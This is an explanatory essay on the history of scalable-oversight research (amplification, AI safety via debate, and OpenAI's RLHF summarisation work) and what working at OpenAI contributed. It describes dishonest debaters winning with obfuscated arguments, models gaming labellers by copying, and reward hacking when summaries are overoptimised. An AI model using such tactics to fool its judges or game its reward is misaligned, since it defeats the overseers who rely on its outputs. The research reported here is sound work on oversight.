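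### Decomposition in 2025 and 2026

Developers now routinely split tasks among copies of a language model, but mostly to get better results rather than to supervise the model. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) describes systems in which people or the models split the tasks.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write code that splits a long text and calls language models on the pieces. On a test that involves comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 unaided, 58 with one level of calls and 76 with three. It scored 43.9 when it could write code but couldn't call other models, so much of the gain came from the code. On questions about large collections of software, though, the score fell from 66 with two levels to 58 with three.

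Some of these systems look a lot like Christiano's. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each copy of the model works on its own subproblem and returns only the answer. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a way to train agents that delegate work to copies of themselves. Nobody has a correct answer for a subtask that an agent has just made up, so the agent must write down criteria for success before the copy starts, which stops it from adjusting them to fit the result. But an agent gets credit for delegating only when the whole task succeeds, so training still depends on an outside test of success, which amplification is supposed to do without.

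Splitting also has limits as an aid to judgment. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested language models on claims with conflicting evidence. The models often picked a side, although they could have reported a conflict. Making them list the evidence for and against before deciding fixed 42% to 55% of these mistakes, depending on the model. On one sample, it removed 17 unjustified one-sided verdicts but added 11 unjustified reports of conflict. Splitting can't supply missing facts either, though *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that it helps models say when they don't know. The salt and sugar example worked because the model already knew both solubilities.

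In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) considered judging alignment research done by AI agents, a task closer to the ones Christiano had in mind. Bowkis and Buhl work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and their co-authors include Geoffrey Irving, who developed the related method of debate at OpenAI. They found it unclear whether amplification, debate or similar methods would work for such research.

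Splitting a task is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they considered it an open question how far this holds for alignment research. One of their reasons was that some parts would still require difficult judgments on which experts disagree, such as how much a test on one model reveals about another.

They also worried about combining the answers. Ten papers might each give evidence that a new model is safe while all relying on the same doubtful assumption, and someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident. This is a problem for amplification because copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes. In the transit example, the copies that estimate costs and risks might all be wrong for the same reason, and the person combining their answers would see only that the answers agreed.

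Other researchers have tried to avoid splitting tasks. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks that are hard to split into smaller ones. Experts in different fields each rule out answers they know to be wrong, so nobody has to know the right one.

### How much of this needed OpenAI

Christiano worked out most of the theory before he took a full-time job at OpenAI. He had interned there earlier in 2016, but a grant from the Future of Life Institute supported his October 2016 post on capability amplification. In it he called the Topic an unlikely research direction for machine-learning researchers and suggested that it might suit people with a philosophical focus.

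Christiano had also written a program, *alba*, that spelled out an early version of the scheme. In its notes, he called the system "theoretical" and explained that he ran it with mocked-up AI capabilities. Slides by Christiano (2017) from that January include a line of code that imports reinforcement learning from a module called "capabilities", as if the powerful algorithm already existed. Writing the program forced him to be precise, but he couldn't use it to find out whether a real model would learn.

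The 2018 experiment used real but small models. The main network processed its puzzles with six layers and used a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols. A program generated all the training data, without human labellers. A good university group could probably have done the same work.

A laboratory was more useful for the next step. Christiano and colleagues expected that imitating a person on realistic questions might require a high-quality language model, and OpenAI planned to bring in real people and more realistic problems. Its researchers later used a related approach to summarise long texts in parts. By 2025, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could pay for access to GPT-5 for *Recursive Language Models*, at an average of about 39 cents a question on the three-level version of the pairs test. Nobody could buy access to a model like that in 2018, so a researcher who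 wanted to try amplification on questions in ordinary language had good reason to work somewhere that was training language models.

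## Geoffrey Irving and AI safety via debate

Iterated amplification depends on a person who can break a hard question into the right smaller ones. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, doubted that people could do this reliably. His alternative was debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Irving came from Google and began working on alignment only after he moved, so he doesn't fit the picture of theorists leaving universities for OpenAI.

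### From film effects to alignment

Irving has a PhD in computer science from Stanford and worked on computational physics and geometry at several companies, including Pixar. According to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, he has screen credits on *Ratatouille*, *WALL•E*, *Up* and *Tintin*. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he said he had avoided machine learning because he disliked the statistics he had seen as a student and preferred subjects with exact equations or proofs. By about 2013 he had noticed that neural networks were getting much better. He had also concluded that even a theorem-proving program needs some common sense about which steps to try, and that machine learning was the way to supply it.

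In 2014 Irving and a colleague tried to build a program that corrected code as people typed it. It didn't work, and neither of them knew much machine learning, so they joined Google Brain to learn it. Irving helped lead a project there on neural networks that prove theorems. He knew about AI safety but had not seen an approach he thought was good. He hoped instead to make the world more secure by proving that software worked correctly.

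Irving talked at length about his research in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) and in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. He gave no reason in either interview for choosing OpenAI. He did say that Christiano was already writing down alignment schemes there that used language models to split up reasoning, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he built on ideas Christiano and Amodei already had. These colleagues may have attracted him, but he didn't say so. When he joined the British government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, he published his reasons in an essay, *Why I joined AISI*.

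Irving left Google for OpenAI, another industrial laboratory but then a nonprofit. Google had plenty of computers and engineers, so he didn't need OpenAI for those. At OpenAI he found people with an alignment research programme he wanted to work on. His case suggests that OpenAI could turn a machine-learning researcher into an alignment theorist, but it isn't evidence that an existing theorist had to go there.

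Irving led the Reflection team before Christiano did. He told 80,000 Hours about a disagreement with Amodei that the two sketched on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well when scaled up. Irving was less confident, because none of the training data would show how a system behaves once it is more capable than people. Debate was meant to let people keep supervising a system past that point.

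### How Irving arrived at debate

Irving liked amplification but had two worries about it. The first was that the person might never think of the most important smaller question. Suppose several people are judging a job applicant and split the task into questions about education and experience. The applicant's name suggests that she is black, and this subtly lowers their opinion at every step. None of them wants to be racist, but none thinks to ask whether the name is affecting the answers. An AI system with a reason to look for mistakes could raise that question.

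His second worry was that answering through many layers of smaller questions might be too inefficient to meet Christiano's requirement that safe AI be competitive. Irving had considered training one system to answer questions and another to explain the answers. But people might not understand the explanations either, so he would need another system to explain those, and this seemed to go on without end.

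AlphaGo's success at learning from its own searches suggested a solution. Irving realised that the second system could look for flaws in the answer, and the third could look for flaws in the second system's criticism. The two sides would then be playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and machine learning was already very good at such games.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules of the debate. Two systems, Alice and Bob, see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The systems train by playing against each other, and each tries only to win.

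"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind, and it can end without anyone listing everything worth knowing about Alaska and Bali.

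Debates can be short because one refuted point is enough to lose. If Alice's answer rests on a thousand claims, Bob can attack the weakest and ignore the rest. The judge has to accept this rule, although speakers in an ordinary debating contest lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie.

The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and training should produce honest systems. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test for each kind of question.

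### Why a weak judge might be enough

They found a reason for optimism in complexity theory, in which Christiano had trained. They modeled the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can solve the problems in a class called P on its own. It can also settle the problems in a class called NP if a much more powerful system gives it a proposed solution to check, much as a person can easily check a completed sudoku that was hard to solve.

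A single winning sequence of moves doesn't prove a claim such as "White can win from this chess position", because White needs a good reply to everything Black might do. A game in which each player makes one move shows how debate helps. Alice claims she can win, and the judge can recognise the winner at the end.

| Alice's move | If Bob goes left | If Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Alice wins | Bob wins |
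| Right | Alice wins | Alice wins |

Alice's claim is true because she can go right and win no matter what Bob does. If the bottom-right ending were a win for Bob, her claim would be false, and Bob could show this by going right. In both cases the judge looks at only one of the four endings. The judge would still look at only one ending in a game with 20 such moves, which has more than a million endings.

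In symbols, Alice's claim is

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that for the question q, there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge H finds for Alice. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can get the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. This class contains everything a computer can work out with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists generally think it is far larger than NP.

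Irving and colleagues gave the example of counting primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second claim. Alice divides that range too, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second claim. She then claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. When Bob disputes the last pair, she has to say which of the two numbers is prime, and the judge checks it and finds that she lied. Four divisions are enough to reach a single number in a range of 16, and 20 are enough for a range of a million.

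They called this an analogy, and it has two large gaps. A person is not a reliable program, and the theory assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to point to.

Some easy questions are also awkward for debate. To defend a claim about the average height of everyone on Earth, Alice would have to halve the population about 33 times to reach one person whom the judge could measure. In his talk slides, *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) suggested a shortcut. Alice states a number, someone picks a person at random, and Alice loses points equal to the square of the difference between her number and that person's height, so her best move is to state the true average. He had no similar fix for a rain forecast based only on intuition about past weather, although ordinary machine learning is good at such forecasts.

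### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The only experiment with results in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw four or six pixels of an image and had to name the digit. The two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing which pixels to show the judge, but they couldn't change them.

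| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, with a liar who can change digits | Debate, with a liar who must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures are the honest debater's win rates. In the last column, a win means the honest debater beat all nine possible lies about an image. Making the liar commit to one digit helped the honest debater a great deal, because otherwise the liar could shift to whichever wrong digit the revealed pixels suggested.

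Irving and colleagues trained only the judge, using a network from a software tutorial. A search program played both debaters, trying 10,000 continuations before each move and using the judge to evaluate each one. The experiment therefore measured what happens when both sides play very well, but did not show that anyone could train a system to debate.

The restriction to true pixels also made the honest debater's task easier than it would be in conversation, where a debater can make things up. The liar succeeded mostly with the digits 8 and 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have had a line. Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the results promising but asked whether lying would still be harder when statements are difficult to check, and whether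 people could judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### Debate and amplification converge

Debate began as a change to amplification, and the two methods remained similar. Both deal with a tree of questions or arguments far too large for a person to read. In amplification, the person chooses the smaller questions and relies on all the answers. In debate, an opposing debater chooses the answer he thinks is most likely to be wrong, and the discussion follows that branch. If strong opponents keep looking and never find a false answer, the judge has reason to trust the whole tree.

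Debate can also reach an answer in fewer steps than amplification. Suppose there are 1,000 holiday destinations and the judge can compare any two. In a debate, Alice names one, and if it isn't the best, Bob can win by naming a better one. Amplification would need about ten rounds of comparison, as in a knockout tournament. But debate has this advantage only if Bob can find the better destination.

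Irving and colleagues described ways to combine amplification and debate. The system that asks the smaller questions in amplification could be trained to look for inconsistencies, which would make amplification more like debate. Developers could also train debaters partly on statements written by people, which would make debate more like amplification. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study, also noted a similarity between the two, since a debate eventually narrows to a claim that is easy to verify.

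By August 2019 the experiments on amplification and debate were converging too. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano said that people who had started with one method were running experiments that looked more like the other. He saw fewer big disagreements between the two groups, and a smaller gap between OpenAI and the people at DeepMind who worked on long-term safety. Both methods depended on how well people reason.

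### Debates between people

Irving and colleagues listed several ways a human judge might fail. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, so if the judge is inclined to believe a false opening statement, Bob might be unable to refute it convincingly. The researchers also admitted that training a very capable AI system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both systems for honesty but kept them as opponents, because they had no definition of honesty to train on and two systems that shared a reward could agree on the same lie.

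For their first, informal trials with people, they built a website where two players see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. If the honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also be green just above or below that spot, and the liar soon has to deny something that a single pixel can settle. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game.

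A debate about quantum computing was less encouraging. Irving argued the honest side before a judge who had some technical background but did not know the field. The judge misunderstood how Irving framed the question, and because the judge said little, nobody corrected the mistake. This made the honest side's case look harder than it was. Irving told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that designing a debate in which only the machines talk had been a mistake, because judges need to ask questions and say what they think so far.

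In February 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell, also at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that researchers can resolve many uncertainties about human reasoning, emotion and bias only by experiment. In a passage quoted in the forum post *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, they explained why this work should not wait. Safety researchers were often limited to video games, robots and simple simulated worlds, while problems on the human side might appear only in realistic discussions, such as those about questions of value. AI systems could not yet have such discussions, but researchers could study them using people.

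The experimenters need to know the right answer, or they can't tell whether the honest side deserved to win. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that they could find two experts who agree on an answer and toss a coin to decide which one lies. To test for bias, they could give the judge two job applications that are identical except for the names. The judge's verdict shouldn't depend on the name, even if nobody knows how good the applicant is.

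Irving also wanted to know how much room for error debate had. He guessed, as did Christiano, that debate might align systems much more capable than the judge if the judge was above some threshold, but would otherwise get nowhere or end in disaster. According to Irving's slides, people appear uncomfortably close to that threshold. To measure the margin, he proposed rewarding debaters more for a successful lie than for a successful honest argument, and raising the difference until honest debaters stopped winning.

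Nobody on the project had run experiments like these, and in 2019 OpenAI set out to hire people who had. Irving's hires included Beth Barnes. *Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes the work that Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving did in the second half of that year. They were looking for rules that would let a non-expert get correct and helpful answers from experts.

Barnes recruited people to debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen them. When dishonest debaters found a trick that worked, the team changed the rules to stop it and tried again. For example, it added cross-examination, in which a debater questions the opponent. These trials served more to find flaws in the rules than to measure how often honest debaters won, which suited a method still being developed. After several rounds, the team encountered a trick that it could not stop.

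### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. The researchers called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In another example using prime numbers, N is a number with hundreds of digits, the product of two large primes that neither Alice nor Bob can find. Bob knows that N is not prime because quick tests show this without revealing the factors. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into 1,024 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. All but one of these statements are true.

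The judge asks Bob which statement is false. Bob doesn't know, and a guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. If the judge treats an argument with no known mistake as sound, Alice wins with a false answer. If the judge accepts Bob's word that there is a mistake somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long argument the same way, even a correct one. Here Bob could show the judge his test instead, but an honest debater will not always have such a simple alternative.

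When Alice lied about how many primes there are below 16, Bob could always find the false half of her claim. The theory gave debaters unlimited computing power, so they could always find such errors. A real AI system may be far more capable than its judge and still be unable to find one false statement among a thousand.

Irving had seen part of the problem before Barnes's experiments. In his slides from April 2019, Alice argues that there are no black swans, since Bob is very clever and would have found one. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence only if he is strong, and the judge may not know whether he is. But Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that the team learned of obfuscated arguments from the human debates, not from theory. The people in those debates had found a way to exploit the weakness deliberately, which is more worrying because a system trained to win could find it too.

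Irving told 80,000 Hours that any method in which AI systems help to supervise AI, including amplification, could run into the same difficulty. The finding, which came from experiments that used no AI, is therefore one of the most important results of the safety team's work on debate.

### Attempts to repair the theory

Theorists have since tried to drop the assumption of unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines a debate in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the better expected result even with limited computing time. This improves on the 2018 theory but covers only questions for which someone can design suitable rules.

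A 2025 proposal, prover-estimator debate, targets obfuscated arguments. One system breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the mistake. In the example with N, Bob could say that each of Alice's 1,024 ranges has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of containing no factor. No single estimate looks suspicious, but together they imply about one factor across all the ranges, so Alice's conclusion doesn't follow. Alice can't show that any estimate is wrong, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

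In 2026, Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that a paper from the previous year on obfuscated arguments, probably this one, contained a flaw and that a revision was coming. Later that year, he told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to the problem.

### Debates between language models

Since 2018, language models have become good enough to debate in ordinary language. Irving discussed one well-known experiment, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, in which the debaters had read a story that the judge had not. The debaters could support their answers with quotations, which software checked against the story, and honest debaters tended to win.

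Irving thought it generally a good paper but was troubled that the honest side still won when the researchers stopped checking quotations. A skilled liar should have been able to invent quotations without the judge knowing. Irving suggested that the models may have been poor at inventing plausible lies, or inclined to tell the truth, or may have given themselves away when they lied. If so, the experiment shows that debate worked with those models, but not that it would work against a determined and capable liar.

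The debates were also much shorter than the dozens of turns Irving had imagined. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models could manage only a couple of turns before their accuracy fell, whereas people can argue productively for hours. This weakness is surprising in systems that can carry out long programming tasks, and it means researchers haven't yet tested the long debates on which the theory depends.

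Simpler forms of criticism already work. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution about a theorist who got the best results on complexity theory proofs when one model wrote the proof and a different model checked it. Models checked their own proofs less strictly. In 2022 Irving had been fairly confident, rightly, that developers would use models to criticise models, but he was less sure about the rest of the scheme. Other researchers have also taken up the fuller version. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a plan for AI systems to debate under a human moderator and credits the 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei.

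### What the work required

OpenAI's contribution at this stage was that Irving could talk to Christiano every day. Irving said he arrived at the idea of debate by thinking about amplification and discussing it with Christiano. He and his co-authors could have worked out the theory at a university or an independent institute, and the digit experiment needed only a small network and a search program.

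The human experiments needed people to debate and judge, money to pay them, and someone who knew how to run a study. A psychology department had more expertise in running studies than OpenAI, which had to recruit it. But the people who invented the debate rules worked at OpenAI, so they could help Barnes change the rules when a debate exposed a weakness. A university group could have gotten the same help from Irving and Christiano, though probably more slowly.

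Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that he regretted how little work followed Barnes's experiments. He failed to get similar studies started at DeepMind, where he went after OpenAI, and for years hardly anyone elsewhere took them up. Many universities had the means to run such experiments, so the main shortage seems to have been of people who wanted to run them. OpenAI had a few such people for a time. Working at a leading laboratory was not enough to produce these studies, since DeepMind had far more money and did not produce them.

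Only the debates between AI systems depended on trained models. Irving told Filan that he, Christiano and Amodei had begun with thought experiments and small mathematical models, and eventually had to try their methods in real language to resolve the remaining uncertainties. As with amplification, this was easier at a laboratory that was training language models. In March 2019, though, the team was still at what Irving called "zero step debate", in which one system answers a question and a person judges the answer.

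## Training language models on human judgments, 2019–2020

In a debate, an AI system has to read an argument, find its weakest point and explain it to a judge. In amplification, a model has to understand whatever smaller questions a person asks. The networks in the 2018 experiments worked only with pixels or a few dozen symbols, so they could do neither. The Reflection team therefore turned to language models, starting with the simpler task of training a model to write text that people prefer.

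OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls language "a necessary ingredient" for both methods, because those methods are meant to uncover the reasoning behind people's preferences. Someone can show which backflip looks better by clicking on a video, but a rule such as "don't lie" makes little sense for a system that doesn't use words.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 post, Christiano recalled trying to train a language model on human judgments in mid-2017. Alec Radford, who worked on language models at OpenAI, helped him build the prototype, which used an older kind of neural network and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano planned to have a working version by mid-2018 and a simple form of amplification by the end of that year, but later judged both timelines about 2.5 times too optimistic. Irving was more convinced than Christiano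 that language was the right area, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on it.

Irving's team had to build a lot of its own software because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, the language model it announced in February 2019. That August, Christiano told Wiblin and Harris that much of the past year's work on debate and amplification had gone into capacity and infrastructure, such as scaling up language models. He wanted models that could follow some of the reasoning people use when they answer questions. But work that makes language models larger and easier to train is also capabilities research, even when it is done for safety.

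### Summaries that copied the source

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published the first results in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on four tasks: continuing a passage from a book in a happy style, continuing one in a vividly descriptive style, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts.

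The method was much the same as for the robots and Atari games, with a reward model that learned from people's choices. Labellers now picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two clips, since someone who has read a long article can judge several summaries of it with little extra effort. The data-labelling company Scale AI supplied the labellers.

The researchers also had to keep the model writing normal English. When they trained it for happy continuations with no such restraint, it produced strings of cheerful words that made no sense. They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2. For a source text x and a summary y, the model's reward was

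R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write that summary, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a summary is 75 words or pieces of words long, and the new model is 20% more likely than the original to produce each one. The new model is then about 870,000 times as likely to write the whole summary. The natural logarithm of 870,000 is about 13.7, and β was 0.03 for Reddit posts, so the penalty is about 0.41. The team had scaled the reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's texts, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the summary's score by more than about 0.41 standard deviations.

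Ziegler and colleagues compared the summaries with those the same model produced after supervised training, in which it learned to imitate summaries written by people. The supervised training used far more than 60,000 examples.

| Task | Human choices used | Compared with | How often labellers preferred the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | Original GPT-2 | 88% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | Original GPT-2 | 86% |
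| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | Supervised training | 97% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | Supervised training | 80% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | Summaries written by people | 96% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | Summaries written by people | 84% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | First three sentences of the post | 45% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | First three sentences of the article | 40% |

The model beat people at summarisation 96% of the time, which was implausible for a model of its size, yet it lost to a program that just copied the first three sentences. The model was mostly copying too, taking whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles, though it skipped greetings and other useless openings.

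Copying keeps a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. They found that 26 of the new model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only claims that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model, which paraphrased more but often mixed up names or facts.

The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Labellers want to work quickly, and they can check whether a sentence appears in the source much faster than they can judge whether a paraphrase is fair. The researchers preferred the human-written summaries. When choosing one summary out of four, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

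Like the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object, the model had learned what its labellers approved of, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. The labellers could have done better here, because anyone can judge a summary of a Reddit post in a few minutes. The researchers blamed poor data, and thought they had made the data worse by collecting judgments continuously while the model trained. Labellers had to answer within about half an hour, so the team often discovered careless work only after training had finished.

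A stranger failure came from a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty during an overnight training run. The model still wrote fluent English, but it was now being trained to produce the text that labellers liked least. Their instructions had told them to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that labellers should be able to stop a training run, as workers can stop the line in a Toyota factory.

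Without running experiments, a theorist could have predicted that a wrong objective would lead to bad behaviour. It would have been much harder to predict that labellers would reward copying, or that a single sign error would produce a competent model trained toward the opposite objective.

### Better data, and a reward model pushed too far

A year later the team returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and better data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and a set of 64,832 comparisons between summaries. The team now collected comparisons in batches and dealt with its labellers directly, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback and answering their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers now agreed with researchers on the better of two summaries 77% of the time, about as often as researchers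 agreed with each other.

Readers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a supervised model about ten times larger, the figure was only 43%. Most of the human writers were Reddit users summarizing their own posts, so the model had not beaten professional editors. But for this task, training on human judgments improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did.

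The larger model also summarized news articles well, although it had received human feedback only on Reddit posts. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that readers rated the model's summaries above the human-written ones after the researchers adjusted for length. This suggests that the model had learned something general about what makes a good summary.

The team also tested the effect of optimizing a model too strongly for its reward model's score. It trained a series of models, each with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model and so more freedom to raise its score. The summaries improved at first. With further training, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but people liked the summaries less and less. By the end, the summaries with the highest scores tended to be the ones people liked least.

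This was the same kind of reward hacking as in the 2017 Pong experiment, where the agent reached situations that the reward model overrated. The team could now measure how far they could train a model before the scores stopped reflecting quality. Developers can stop training earlier when the task is summarizing Reddit posts, because people can see the summaries getting worse, but they might not notice a decline in work that people can't judge.

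### The Reflection team in October 2020

By October 2020, Irving had gone to DeepMind and Christiano was running the team. That month Christiano posted a job advertisement, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. The team had seven members and hoped to add one or two more in the next few months. GPT-3, OpenAI's newest language model, had 175 billion parameters, and customers were already using it through the company's API, which let their programs send text to the model and receive its reply.

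The team spent about 20% of its effort on making the models behind the API more helpful, using methods that already worked. Another 60% went into tasks too hard for people to evaluate, mainly summarising texts longer than the labellers had time to read. A weaker model would work on short passages, and people would use its output to supervise a stronger model on longer ones. This was close to amplification, which Christiano had tried two years earlier, but only on puzzles. The last 20% covered debates between people and theoretical work on questions that nobody knew how to oversee, such as how a judge could use things a model had learned that the judge didn't know.

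About 70 people supplied answers and judgments for training, and the team wrote software to manage their work. The software might, for example, take a passage from a book, collect several people's answers to questions about it, run a language model on those answers, and send the result to someone else to evaluate. Other team members watched training runs, worked out why models were learning badly, and designed experiments. This was mostly engineering, very different from the complexity theory Christiano had trained in. He hoped that ideas would move from theory to prototypes to products, and he saw that process as practice for aligning much more powerful AI at OpenAI or elsewhere.

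GPT-3 came four years after Christiano's post on prosaic AI. He wrote that it was similar enough to prosaic AI for the team to study important alignment problems without relying on speculation. He didn't think GPT-3 was dangerous, but thought that systems like it could threaten human survival if developers kept scaling them up.

In the advertisement, Christiano quoted Yudkowsky's praise of the 2020 summarisation work as "directly, straight-up relevant to real alignment problems". Christiano added in the comments that Yudkowsky still thought the team was "pretty doomed" and did not endorse its plans. As Christiano understood it, Yudkowsky thought the team had only moved the hardest difficulties into the vaguest part of its plan. Christiano hoped that one side would eventually convince the other about whether prosaic AI could be aligned.

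Another commenter doubted that customers wanted a helpful model, writing that they might pay for the best available text predictor but not for one "muddied" by OpenAI's idea of helpfulness. Christiano replied that a pure text predictor is better for people who want text like that on the internet, but that these people were a minority of the API's users. OpenAI discovered two years later, with ChatGPT, that he was right about the market.

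### What outsiders could have done

The work of 2019 and 2020 is the strongest argument for having been at OpenAI, because researchers elsewhere could not train GPT-3 on human judgments. They did have access to much of the earlier work.

| Date | What outsiders could get | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | The 774-million-parameter GPT-2, free to download | OpenAI's system for training it on human judgments |
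| September 2019 | Code for a simpler version of the method, and some of the labellers' choices | Code that worked with models of more than 124 million parameters |
| From June 2020 | GPT-3 through the API, for users whom OpenAI approved | The model itself, and a general service for retraining it |
| September 2020 | The 64,832 comparisons, and the 1.3-billion-parameter models to run | The 6.7-billion-parameter models and the training code |

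A good university group could therefore have attempted the 2019 experiment on the same model. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Florian Böhm and co-authors, who worked outside OpenAI, had also just trained a summarisation model on human evaluations. Böhm's group studied news articles in more detail, while the OpenAI team used larger models and more tasks.

The 2020 experiment would have been harder for an academic laboratory to run, but probably not impossible. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model on the reward took about 320 GPU-days. At about $3 per GPU-hour, a typical cloud price at the time, one run would have cost about $23,000. Thousands of hours of labelling and many other runs would have added to the cost. A large laboratory might have been able to afford this. It could also have used a large enough existing model, because Google had released T5, with 11 billion parameters, in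 October 2019.

Outsiders were slow to catch up. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an open-source version of the Reddit work, released with code and trained models three and a half years after the original. The paper lists more than 20 details that a programmer has to get right. Experience was harder to obtain than computing power, as it had been when Rahtz tried to repeat the 2017 experiment.

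Outsiders with access to GPT-3 could send it text and study the replies, which was enough to test prompts or look for mistakes. In 2020 OpenAI's API gave them no general way to change the model. OpenAI began letting customers train GPT-3 on their own examples in 2021, but they still couldn't train it against their own reward model. Only insiders could work on the full model, see how real customers used it and give those customers an improved version. Ryan Lowe, a member of the team, later led the effort to apply its methods to OpenAI's products, and that effort grew into a separate team.

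Being early may have mattered less for the more ambitious research. In the comments on his 2023 post, Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and task-splitting to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but now thought he had been wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work had not gone well on GPT-3 either. He conceded that alignment researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that worked with smaller models. He considered this the most compelling argument that the work had achieved little. The argument weakens the case for having been at OpenAI in 2020, though not the case for the practical experience he valued.

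### OpenAI's effect on the pace of AI

In his advertisement, Christiano listed OpenAI's commercial interest as an advantage. GPT-3 was trained to predict text from the internet, but customers wanted it to help them. Fixing this mattered to OpenAI's "bottom line", so the company had a reason to use the team's results. But by the same reasoning, the team was making OpenAI's products more valuable, which critics think drew money and competitors into AI and brought dangerous systems closer.

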